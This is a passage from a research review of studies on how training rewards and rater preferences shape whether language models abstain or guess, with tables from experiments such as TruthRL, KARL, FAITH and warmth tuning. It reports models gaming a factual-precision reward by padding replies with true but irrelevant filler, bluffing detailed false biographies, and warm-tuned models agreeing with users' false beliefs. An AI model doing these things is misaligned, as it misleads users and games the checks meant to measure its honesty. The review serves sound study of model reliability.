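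*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) compares each model with an imaginary one that answers every question with "I don't know". A correct answer beats the imaginary model, an incorrect one loses to it, and an abstention ties. This is equivalent to a penalty of one point per error and a reject threshold of 50%. After fine-tuning, a version of the open model Qwen won more often than it lost. Fine-tuning also led Google's Gemma to give more correct answers, but its errors increased enough to shift the comparison in favour of always abstaining.

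*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for rating honesty from 1 to 5. A confident, entirely wrong reply gets 1, an unconfident wrong one gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. If a confident right answer gets 5, the threshold for answering is again 50%. But a confident reply with only minor errors also gets 3, so a biography with one invented date might tie with "I don't know". Adding a helpfulness rating could then easily put the biography ahead.

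A judge using WildBench's rubric can rank the two in the opposite order, so the ranking depends heavily on the instructions the developer gives the judge. A developer can change a language model judge's instructions far more easily than a crowd's habits.

### Raters who check, and users who lose by errors

Clearer instructions can make errors count for more in raters' scores. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some crowd workers checked each reply for a list of specific errors. Their overall scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than those of workers without the list. But the list included refusals as well as factual errors, so a developer who copied it without separating honest abstentions from unhelpful refusals might make raters harsher on both.

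Access to facts probably helps too. The judges who mostly preferred Goren and colleagues' less specific replies were able to look facts up.

Developers can also correct the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained an existing one further on high-confidence and low-confidence copies of better and worse replies, rewarding high confidence on the better replies and low confidence on the worse ones. Afterwards the model scored the worse replies higher when they expressed low confidence, and its ranking of the original replies, without confidence lines, didn't change significantly. This method needs no new fact-checking, but its labels still come from the old preferences. If raters preferred a false reply because it was specific, the correction would train the reward model to score that reply higher when it was stated confidently.

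People treat uncertainty differently when errors have consequences for them. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game about capital cities with help from an AI agent called Marvin. Players who relied on Marvin gained a point if its answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, while those who chose to look up the answer scored zero. Each version of the game had 25 players, who each played 50 rounds.

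In one version, Marvin sounded confident only when it was right and unsure only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. Over the whole game, they made the right decision 97% of the time, on questions chosen because few people know the answers. They could hardly have done this if Marvin had never expressed uncertainty.

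In other versions, Marvin's stated confidence was wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and then reliable for the remaining 30. In those 30 rounds, players who had seen confident wrong answers made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players who had seen hedged right answers. The confident errors left players worse at using Marvin's later answers, including its hedges, while the needless hedges did no lasting harm.

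Losing points in a trivia game has much lower stakes than following bad medical advice, and Zhou and colleagues measured what players did, not which version of Marvin they liked. But the players had a reason to care about errors that most raters lack, because they lost a point each time they relied on a wrong answer and found out immediately.

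## Training experiments that reward detail, helpfulness or warmth

A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a bonus for specific or interesting answers and one without. The experimenter would then count how often each copy abstains and grade the guesses it makes when forced to answer. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment. The closest experiments rewarded helpfulness, correct detail or informative answers, or trained a model to sound warm. Most measured errors, and only a few measured abstention.

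One experiment varies a reward that is loosely about style and measures abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three rewards: one for right answers alone, one that also subtracts points for length, and one designed to make the model stop reasoning once it notices that information is missing. As the title states, rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention on questions that lack a needed detail. This fits the worry that rewarding detail erodes abstention, since the efficiency reward favors saying less. But the experiment targeted long-winded reasoning rather than specific answers, and the third reward is close to rewarding abstention itself because it depends on recognizing missing information.

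### Helpfulness and longer biographies

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied why ordinary preference tuning makes models state more falsehoods. They started with Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, and trained it on 3,200 human-written replies. This model then wrote four replies to each of about 20,000 further instructions and rated them itself on a five-point scale. The researchers used DPO to train the model towards its highest-rated reply to each instruction and away from its lowest-rated one.

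The rating instructions came close to rewarding specific and interesting answers. A reply earned its fifth point by being "impeccably tailored to the user's question" and "engaging, and insightful". A bare "I don't know" would probably have earned one point at most. The model also scored its own replies, so it was unlikely to detect a false claim that had been plausible enough for it to generate.

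The table shows how this helpfulness tuning affected answers to three sets of factual requests. The factual score is average factual precision, and the lengths are apparently in characters.

| Requests | Length | Supported claims | Errors | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,221 → 1,494 | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 |
| Alpaca Fact | 969 → 1,586 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 |
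| FAVA | 912 → 1,540 | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 |

The tuned model gave more correct facts and made more errors on all three. What differs is the quality of the additions. On biographies, it added 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 errors per reply, so only about 30% of the extra claims were right, which is worse than its earlier average. This is what one would expect if the model had begun to include facts it was less sure of. On Alpaca Fact, a set of 241 factual requests on varied topics, about 53% of the extra claims were right, which is better than its earlier average. There, the model had apparently been leaving out things it knew. (On FAVA, most of the extra claims were right, but the score still fell slightly because it gives every reply equal weight, however many claims the reply contains.)

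A preference for fuller replies doesn't always lower accuracy, but it does more damage when the subject is obscure, as many people in the biography set are. In one example, Lin and colleagues asked for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, an actress in the film *Hello, Dolly!* Before helpfulness tuning, the model wrote a fairly short reply that gave only her year of birth, 1943. Afterwards, it wrote a ten-point list that contained many false facts and gave her birth date as 20 July 1943. A third version, also trained for factuality, wrote a shorter reply again but gave 27 May 1943. At least one of these exact dates is wrong, and none of the three replies included a warning that the model had little information about her. When asked about Ji Sung, a famous South Korean actor, all three versions gave detailed and mostly correct replies.

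Training on replies written by people was a larger source of errors than preference tuning. The original Llama-2 model, given a few example biographies in its prompt, scored 53.1, with 15.3 supported claims and 13.5 errors. Training on the human-written replies cut the score to 44.7 before preference tuning began. Lin and colleagues suggest that those replies contained facts the model had never learned, so imitating them trained it to make claims it had no basis for.

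A test of this idea on a smaller model varied the source of the preferred biographies. When the model wrote both the preferred and rejected biographies and a fact-checker chose between them, the score after DPO was 41.6. When the preferred biographies came from a version of the model that could look things up, the score was 23.5, although those biographies were much more accurate. The model seems to have copied the detail without the knowledge behind it. A developer who rewards specific answers from well-informed writers could therefore teach a model to bluff, even if every answer in the training data is true.

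Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained these models at full size. Helpfulness tuning lowered the biography score from 53.9 to 51.6, a drop of 2.3 points, close to the original 2.4. The Alpaca Fact score, which rose in the original experiment, fell slightly from 44.3 to 43.7. The harm on biographies is therefore small but has now appeared twice, while the benefit on broader questions is doubtful.

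As a remedy, Lin and colleagues trained the model on its own replies to factual requests and added preference pairs ranked by a fact-checker. The resulting model gave 25.9 supported claims and 28.5 errors per biography, making it more informative and more accurate than the model tuned for helpfulness alone. A judge liked the two models about equally in the original experiment, but in Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, the judge preferred the new model only 38% of the time. The reproduction had to use substitute reward models, which may have contributed to the gap.

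### Rewarding only the details that are true

A reward can also count details directly and give credit only for those that a fact-checker confirms. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way with a variant of GRPO. The model reasons at length before it answers. A faster version of VERISCORE then checks the claims in the answer. If the reply has the required format, its reward is

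$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,w$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number supported. The first term is roughly factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that a reply without claims doesn't mean dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the reply to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted reply gets −1.

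Chen and colleagues trained the model with several values of the two weights. The results below are averages over six sets of requests. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
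| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the third row, a small bonus for detail raised both precision and the number of correct facts, but judges liked those replies least. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked about a lawyer named Leon Wildes. The reply described him as an immigration attorney, included a caveat that the model had few details about his work, and continued with a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

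Such padding raises the precision term as well as the detail term, because general facts are easy to get right. Going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward through the detail bonus, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.04. The bonus may have nudged the model towards padding that the precision term then rewarded heavily, but with a bonus this small, some of the difference between the two rows could be chance.

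The last three rows are the best evidence here on the effect of increasing a reward for detail. When $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.1, with the preference term in place, supported claims rose from 29.0 to 44.2 and unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0. Leaving out a doubtful claim is a minor form of abstention, and the model did it less as the bonus increased. However, its precision hardly changed, and it still made fewer errors than before training.

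The formula implies an effect in the same direction. With no detail bonus, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the reply's current score on the first term. For a reply with 30 of its 40 claims supported, that threshold is 73%. It falls to 72% when the bonus's weight, $\lambda$, is 0.01, and to 65% when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

If $\lambda$ were 1, a claim added to the same reply would need only a 31% chance of being supported to raise the expected reward. A claim certain to fail the check would still lower the reward, because the bonus counts only supported claims. If the bonus were $\log(1+T)$, which counts every claim, even a claim certain to fail would raise the reward. Lin and colleagues' helpfulness judge was closer to this second kind of bonus because it had no independent way to check facts.

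The floor doesn't protect an abstention, though. A plain "I don't know" scores zero on the first two terms, as it does under VERISCORE, while a single claim with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average. The preference term could add 0.1 for the abstention if the judge rated it above the untrained model's reply, but a biography with three supported claims out of ten already scores 0.27. The reject threshold for a whole reply is therefore close to zero, as it is on benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong.

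The easiest way to earn reward on an unfamiliar topic is to abstain and then change the subject. In Amatya and colleagues' version of this training, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez replied that it wasn't sure it had any information about him. It then explained what garden designers do, named three famous ones, and apologized again for knowing nothing about Suarez. This reply scored 0.93 on the precision term, close to the maximum of 1. When asked for a biography of the humorist Shaolin, a model made a similar admission and then gave a history of the Shaolin Temple. That reply scored 0.84. The models still abstained, but the reward encouraged, or at least did not discourage, surrounding the abstention with filler.

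A stricter reward avoids this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reply 1 point if evidence supports everything in it and 0 if anything in it is wrong. The reward is intended not to penalize "I do not know". Adding a claim can't raise the reward, and a wrong claim reduces it to 0.

### What happened to abstention

Chen and colleagues' main results cover precision, detail and win rates. Amatya and colleagues also measured abstention, for this method and four others. They used each method to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are written to invite common misconceptions. They also asked for biographies and other long replies.

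None of the five methods clearly beat the untrained model. Two results on long replies were statistically significant improvements, but one was very small, and the other came from a model that had started answering requests for biographies in about three words.

*KnowRL* (2025) rewards a model for right answers and for abstaining, and checks the facts in its reasoning. *FAITH* (2026) first estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and rewards suitable answers and refusals. FactAlign trains a model to write replies with many supported facts.

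All the methods except FactAlign start with supervised training on example replies, then train on a reward or on preferences. The table shows how often the models abstained after each stage. "Abstained" means the grader marked the reply "not attempted", so it can include vague answers.

| Method | SimpleQA: abstained after examples | After full training | Right when answering | TruthfulQA: abstained after examples | After full training | Right when answering |
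|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 81.2% | 18.1% | – | 10.8% | 46.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 86.0% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 47.5% |
| FactAlign | – | 81.3% | 17.1% | – | 11.1% | 48.9% |
| *KnowRL* | 83.1% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 45.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 41.6% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| *FAITH* | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

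Chen and colleagues' method made the model abstain less often on SimpleQA, as would be expected if rewarding detail erodes abstention. Before training, the model got 34 questions right and 154 wrong, and declined 812. After training, it got 52 right (18 more) and 534 wrong (380 more), and declined 414.

On TruthfulQA, the same model changed in the opposite direction. Its abstentions rose from about 88 questions to about 301, while its right answers fell from about 340 to 189 and its wrong answers fell by only about 60. A simple drop in its reject threshold can't explain why it abstained much less on the test where it rarely knew the answer and much more on the test where it often did. If the grades are accurate, the model had become worse at telling which questions to decline, at least between the two tests.

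The table shows that the whole change in abstention came before the model received any reward, so the reward for detail did not cause it. After supervised training alone, the model abstained on 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and 36.5% of TruthfulQA questions, and reinforcement learning moved each figure by less than half a percentage point.

That supervised stage used 3,000 examples in which the model reasons at length and then gives a detailed reply. Chen and colleagues chose each example from ten candidates, taking the one with the highest factual precision. If their software assigned zero precision to replies that make no claims, as Amatya and colleagues' scoring does, this selection would have removed nearly every plain "I don't know". Training on the remaining examples could then have taught the model to answer even when it didn't know, much as LaMDA's filtered dialogue might have. Nobody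 has tested this by returning the abstentions to the training examples.

The change in format is another possible explanation. The trained model used the required layout in 83% of its biographies but in only 6% of its SimpleQA answers and under 1% of its TruthfulQA answers, so it handled short questions differently from the task it was trained on. Its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the untrained model's. A long, loose reply to a TruthfulQA question may neither state nor contradict the reference answer, and the grader would then count it as not attempted even though it contains no admission of ignorance. Switching graders also changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels for some models, but accuracy fell under both graders.

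The reinforcement learning was weak. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps, about 11% of the published amount, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the full model. The average reward barely changed during training. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original experiment, and the number of supported claims fell. They also used the released configuration, which sets $\lambda$ to zero, as Chen and colleagues did for their main model. The only reward for detail therefore came from the first term, which scores an error-free reply slightly higher if it has 50 supported claims than if it has one.

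Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once. The partial exception is Chen and colleagues' method, which they had first run without the preference term. That model abstained on 40.1% of SimpleQA questions and 35.5% of TruthfulQA questions, so the drop on SimpleQA is probably not a fluke of one run. But the drop is evidence about a set of example replies, and it is almost no evidence about what a strong reward for detail would do.

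FactAlign is a cleaner test in one respect, because it started from the untrained model with no supervised stage of its own. It counts a reply as good if it scores above the model's average on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported facts, up to a target of 100. This strongly favors detail, and abstention hardly changed on either test. But the number of supported facts in the model's long replies didn't rise (for biographies, it fell from 12.0 to 11.7), so the experiment can't show whether more detail would have made the model abstain less.

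### Rewards that allow abstention but don't produce it

A reward that credits refusals can still produce a model that almost never refuses. *FAITH* rewards suitable refusals, and its method estimated that the model did not know the answers to between 17% and 56% of the questions in its test sets. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the model in FAITH's original set-up, it refused essentially none of those questions. On SimpleQA, the model went from declining 81.2% of questions to answering all of them, getting 49 right and 951 wrong.

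The example replies again seem to be responsible. They were short reference answers from question-answering datasets, and after training on them the model abstained on only 0.1% of SimpleQA questions. The average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. Because nearly every example gave an exact answer, the model did not learn that it could respond in any other way, and later rewards for refusing could have little effect because it almost never refused. This is the clearest case in these experiments of training that removed abstention. It is also an extreme case of training for specific answers, although the answers were terse rather than detailed.

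The result also gives a rough estimate of how often the untrained model was right to abstain. When the *FAITH* model had to answer every question, it got only 49 of the 1,000 right. Even if all 49 were among the 812 that the untrained model had declined, 94% of those abstentions would have been on questions that the new model got wrong. The retraining may have changed what the model could recall, so this only approximates the forced-guess test. Still, most of the abstentions that the model lost were well placed.

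With *KnowRL*, the risk was the reverse. It gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so abstaining earns more whenever the model is less than two-thirds sure. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the model its developers released declined 93.0%, compared with 10.2% before training, and its right answers fell from nine to two. When Amatya and colleagues calculated its accuracy the way the developers do, the figure nevertheless rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that calculation leaves out the questions the model declined. (The developers had reported a rise from 1.9% to 4.6%.)

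In Amatya and colleagues' own training runs with this reward, the model ended up refusing about 0.2% of the time when they used the learning rate in the paper and began with a supervised stage. With the learning rate in the released code, or without the supervised stage, it ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. An experimenter who compared two rewards with a single run each could easily mistake an effect of the training setup for an effect of the reward.

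### Warmth as a conversational style

A model trained to give more detail may make more errors simply because it makes more claims. Training a model to change only its tone avoids that problem. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and then tested how often they were wrong. They used supervised training on rewritten replies rather than a reward, but this is the closest test of whether a conversational style can affect reliability.

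The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. The prompt asked for empathy, reassurance and a relaxed tone, but also told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail and add very little. The training data therefore gave the models no new false facts to copy.

The warm models still made more errors than the originals on all four tests. Their error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, or 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

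Ibrahim and colleagues found that reply length, a general loss of capability and retraining alone didn't explain the increase in errors. The warm replies were shorter on average (734 characters compared with 877), and the increase was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Four of the five models did about as well as before on a broad multiple-choice test. Three models retrained on "cold" rewrites of the same replies had error rates ranging from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models.

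The cold rewrites were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. A preference for specific answers is probably closer to that style than to warmth, so the experiment gives little reason to think that specificity would have the same effect as warmth. Interesting answers are harder to classify, because they may well be warm but can also be blunt. The study does show that a change of style can make a model less accurate even when the training replies keep the facts intact.

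It also doesn't establish whether the warm models abstained less. The main results are error rates, which can rise because a model has stopped saying "I don't know" or because it now gets questions wrong that it used to get right. The large effect of users' false beliefs suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least some of the errors, since a model that agrees with a user that London is the capital of France probably knows the right answer. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, but refusing a request for safety reasons is different from admitting ignorance, and the training data deliberately included rewritten refusals.

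### Rewarding informative answers and abstention together

A developer who worries that rewarding specificity leaves abstention with no credit can reward both. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) did this with questions that have several correct answers at different levels of detail. Some came from Yona and colleagues' ranked lists, which might give a birthplace as a town, a county or a country. Others had several correct items, such as the awards a person has won, and a longer correct list counted as more informative.

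The first stage of training depends on what the model already says. If its answer is right but could be more informative, it learns an answer one level up. If the answer is already at the top level, it learns nothing from that question. If the answer is wrong, it learns to say "I don't know". The second stage ranks replies by a reward:

- $1/\sqrt{j}$ for a right answer at level $j$, where level 1 is the most informative
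- 0 for abstaining
- −1 for a wrong answer

The reject threshold is 50% for a top-level answer and 59% for an answer one level down, which earns 0.71 if correct. A model that is 70% sure of the town and 80% sure of the county should name the town, since that earns 0.40 on average, compared with 0.37 for the county. If it is only 60% sure of the town, it should name the county. So the reward favours specific answers but still gives the model a reason to answer more broadly when it is less sure.

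The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions that Cohen and colleagues did not use in training. They report precision and recall, and the other figures are calculated from those two. The original model was counted as answering every question.

| Questions | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after | Abstained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 20.1% | 32.7% |
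| PopQA | 38.5% | 61.5% | 35.9% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% | 71.1% | 21.5% | 13.3% | 65.2% |

On TriviaQA, the trained model lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 26 wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, about 81% of its abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong. It answered 67% of the questions with an error rate of 30%, compared with 64% and 38% for a simple filter that withheld answers when the probability of the first word was low. Its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2 on the questions with ranked answers.

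This is good evidence that a model can learn to give more specific answers and to abstain more at the same time. Both stages contributed, since with either one alone the model still answered 82% to 88% of the TriviaQA questions. But every version learned about abstaining and informative answers together. To isolate the effect of preferring informative answers, Cohen and colleagues would have needed another version that earned the same reward for a right answer at any level, and it might have abstained as often or more.

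There were also signs that the training did some harm. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's errors. In 84% of the cases the original model had been wrong too, and in 3% the trained model had abstained but their software didn't detect it. In the remaining 13%, the trained model's answers were much longer than the original model's. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

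A reward can also favour abstentions that are specific. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model on questions that can't be answered as asked, and rewarded it for declining and correctly identifying what was missing. It became better at both while keeping strong performance on answerable questions. For the dog whose prescription is in milligrams per kilogram, such a reply would be that the dose depends on the dog's weight. A rater who wants specific replies would have much less reason to mark that down than a bare "I don't know".

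## Training experiments that reward correct answers or abstention

A model may stop abstaining even if its raters don't favor specific answers. Developers now do much of their training with a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference and gives a point if they match. The program gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong guess, which puts the reject threshold at zero even though the program doesn't judge style. If this reward is enough to remove abstention, a low abstention rate in a released model is weak evidence of what its raters liked.

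### Rewarding only right answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. They instructed the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on problems that have no answer, some of which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or blur a necessary detail. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the question is which number is missing. Without the words "starting with 1", there is no single answer. The trained model assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

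All four models declined to answer less often after training. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models' rates fell to 1% or less. Refusals also fell on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although the training used only math.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Afterwards, the three larger models declined between 70% and 99% of the questions in each unanswerable set. The smallest model hardly changed until the share of unanswerable training problems reached 30%. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on one small set of competition problems.

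The 99% score doesn't show that the model could tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones, because all the factual test questions were unanswerable and all the answerable ones were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. A manual check also found that only 87% of the training problems altered by o3-mini were truly unanswerable, so some of the training rewarded the model for declining problems that had answers.

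In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare training methods on answerable questions (a different Wei led the SimpleQA paper). They trained two models in several ways on the same factual questions. The table shows averages over four sets of test questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

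| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Imitating reference answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Preference tuning | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL's three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
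| Imitating reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Preference tuning | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL's three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Rewarding only right answers removed abstention almost completely, and so did imitating reference answers, as in *FAITH*'s supervised stage. Preference tuning left the abstention rate unchanged in one model and raised it in the other. These results are good evidence that abstention can disappear without any reward for style. They are weaker evidence that preference tuning is harmless, because its effect depends on which replies the preferences favour, and a preference for specific answers might have had a different effect.

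The two explanations also overlap, since right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a coarse answer and so rewards one kind of specificity.

Some of the abstentions lost in training become correct answers. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), rewarding only correct answers cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate from 32.5% to zero on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and wrong ones by 18.5. The model probably learned to recall more, and some of its earlier abstentions had been unnecessary, so the drop in abstention overstates the harm.

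### TruthRL's three-way reward

A reward for right answers alone scores abstentions and errors the same. Wei and colleagues instead gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer when GRPO compares replies to the same question. Under this scheme, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

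As the table shows, errors fell steeply. Llama's error rate dropped from 53% to 21%, and it kept nearly all its right answers. Qwen lost more, about 4 of its 23 right answers per 100 questions, and abstained more than two-thirds of the time.

The outcomes were better when the models also received search results. On CRAG, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, Llama's errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, its abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained only for right answers was wrong nearly every time.

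### Why training can end in constant abstention

The three-way reward doesn't always settle at a sensible abstention rate. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with it on Natural Questions, and in one run the model soon abstained on every question. They traced the problem to how GRPO turns rewards into a training signal. Each reply in a group gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

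where $r_i$ is the reply's reward, $\bar r$ the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and replies with negative scores less likely.

If a group of eight replies contains seven wrong answers and one abstention, each wrong answer earns a reward of −1 and the abstention earns 0. Normalised within the group, these rewards become about −0.4 and +2.6, so training favours abstaining. The same is true of every group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, such groups made up most of those that affect abstention.

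The model should learn to abstain on those questions, but each update changes the whole model, so it can also start abstaining on questions it could have learned to answer. As abstentions become more common, the groups contain fewer right answers to counteract the shift toward abstaining. Once every reply in every group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, every score is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues saw this collapse when they used 64 questions per update. With 128 or 256, accuracy still dropped early in training, but less severely.

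Rewarding only right answers leads to the opposite problem, a model that never abstains. Any abstention in a group with a right answer scores below average and becomes less likely, while a group with no right answer changes nothing because every reply earns the same reward. Training can therefore only push the abstention rate down, and once the rate reaches zero, a later reward for abstaining has no effect. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, a first stage rewarded only right answers and a second stage gave a full point for abstaining on questions the model kept getting wrong. The model still never abstained, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the second stage to reward. The same two problems may explain why *KnowRL*'s models ended up refusing almost never or almost always, depending on the set-up.

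A heavier penalty for errors doesn't help a model learn to abstain when every reply in a group is an answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out that, with their own reward, a larger penalty for answering lowers all the rewards in such a group equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases each reply's reward on the group of replies to the same question. If at least one reply is right, right answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first stage, half of the questions reward only right answers, so that the model improves its answers before abstentions can dominate. On Natural Questions, Llama's right answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, its errors fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, and it abstained on 40.6%.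 With the fixed three-way reward, it answered 34.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 53.6%.

This rule can treat the model as knowing an answer that it rarely gets right. In a group of eight, the rule punishes abstaining if a single guess happens to be correct, even though the model gets the question wrong the other seven times.

### Varying the reward for abstaining

If a model followed its reward exactly, a developer could set how cautious it is by changing the points for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The experiment added "I don't know" as a fifth option and varied its reward, while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for an error. The threshold column applies the decision-theory formula to each reward for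 "I don't know".

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
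| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The first row for each model fits the theory well. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining at a 25% threshold. In the rows below, Qwen abstains gradually more often, while Granite jumps from almost never abstaining to abstaining on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows may be due to chance, but Granite's jump is far too large for that.

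On open-ended mathematics, a reward of −0.25 for abstaining did not change how often Granite abstained. The model had originally abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After supervised training in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", the model could respond to the reward. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it then abstained on 39% of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% before any training to 26%, but its correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

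Other experiments differ on how finely the reward for abstaining controls how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues set this reward to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions in CRAG. Zhang and colleagues varied it from −1 to 0 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found an abrupt change. At −1, where abstaining earns the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, it answered far fewer questions, and raising the reward further made little difference. With a reward of −0.9, a model that perfectly maximised its expected reward would abstain only when its chance of being correct was below 5%, so it would have abstained on very few questions.

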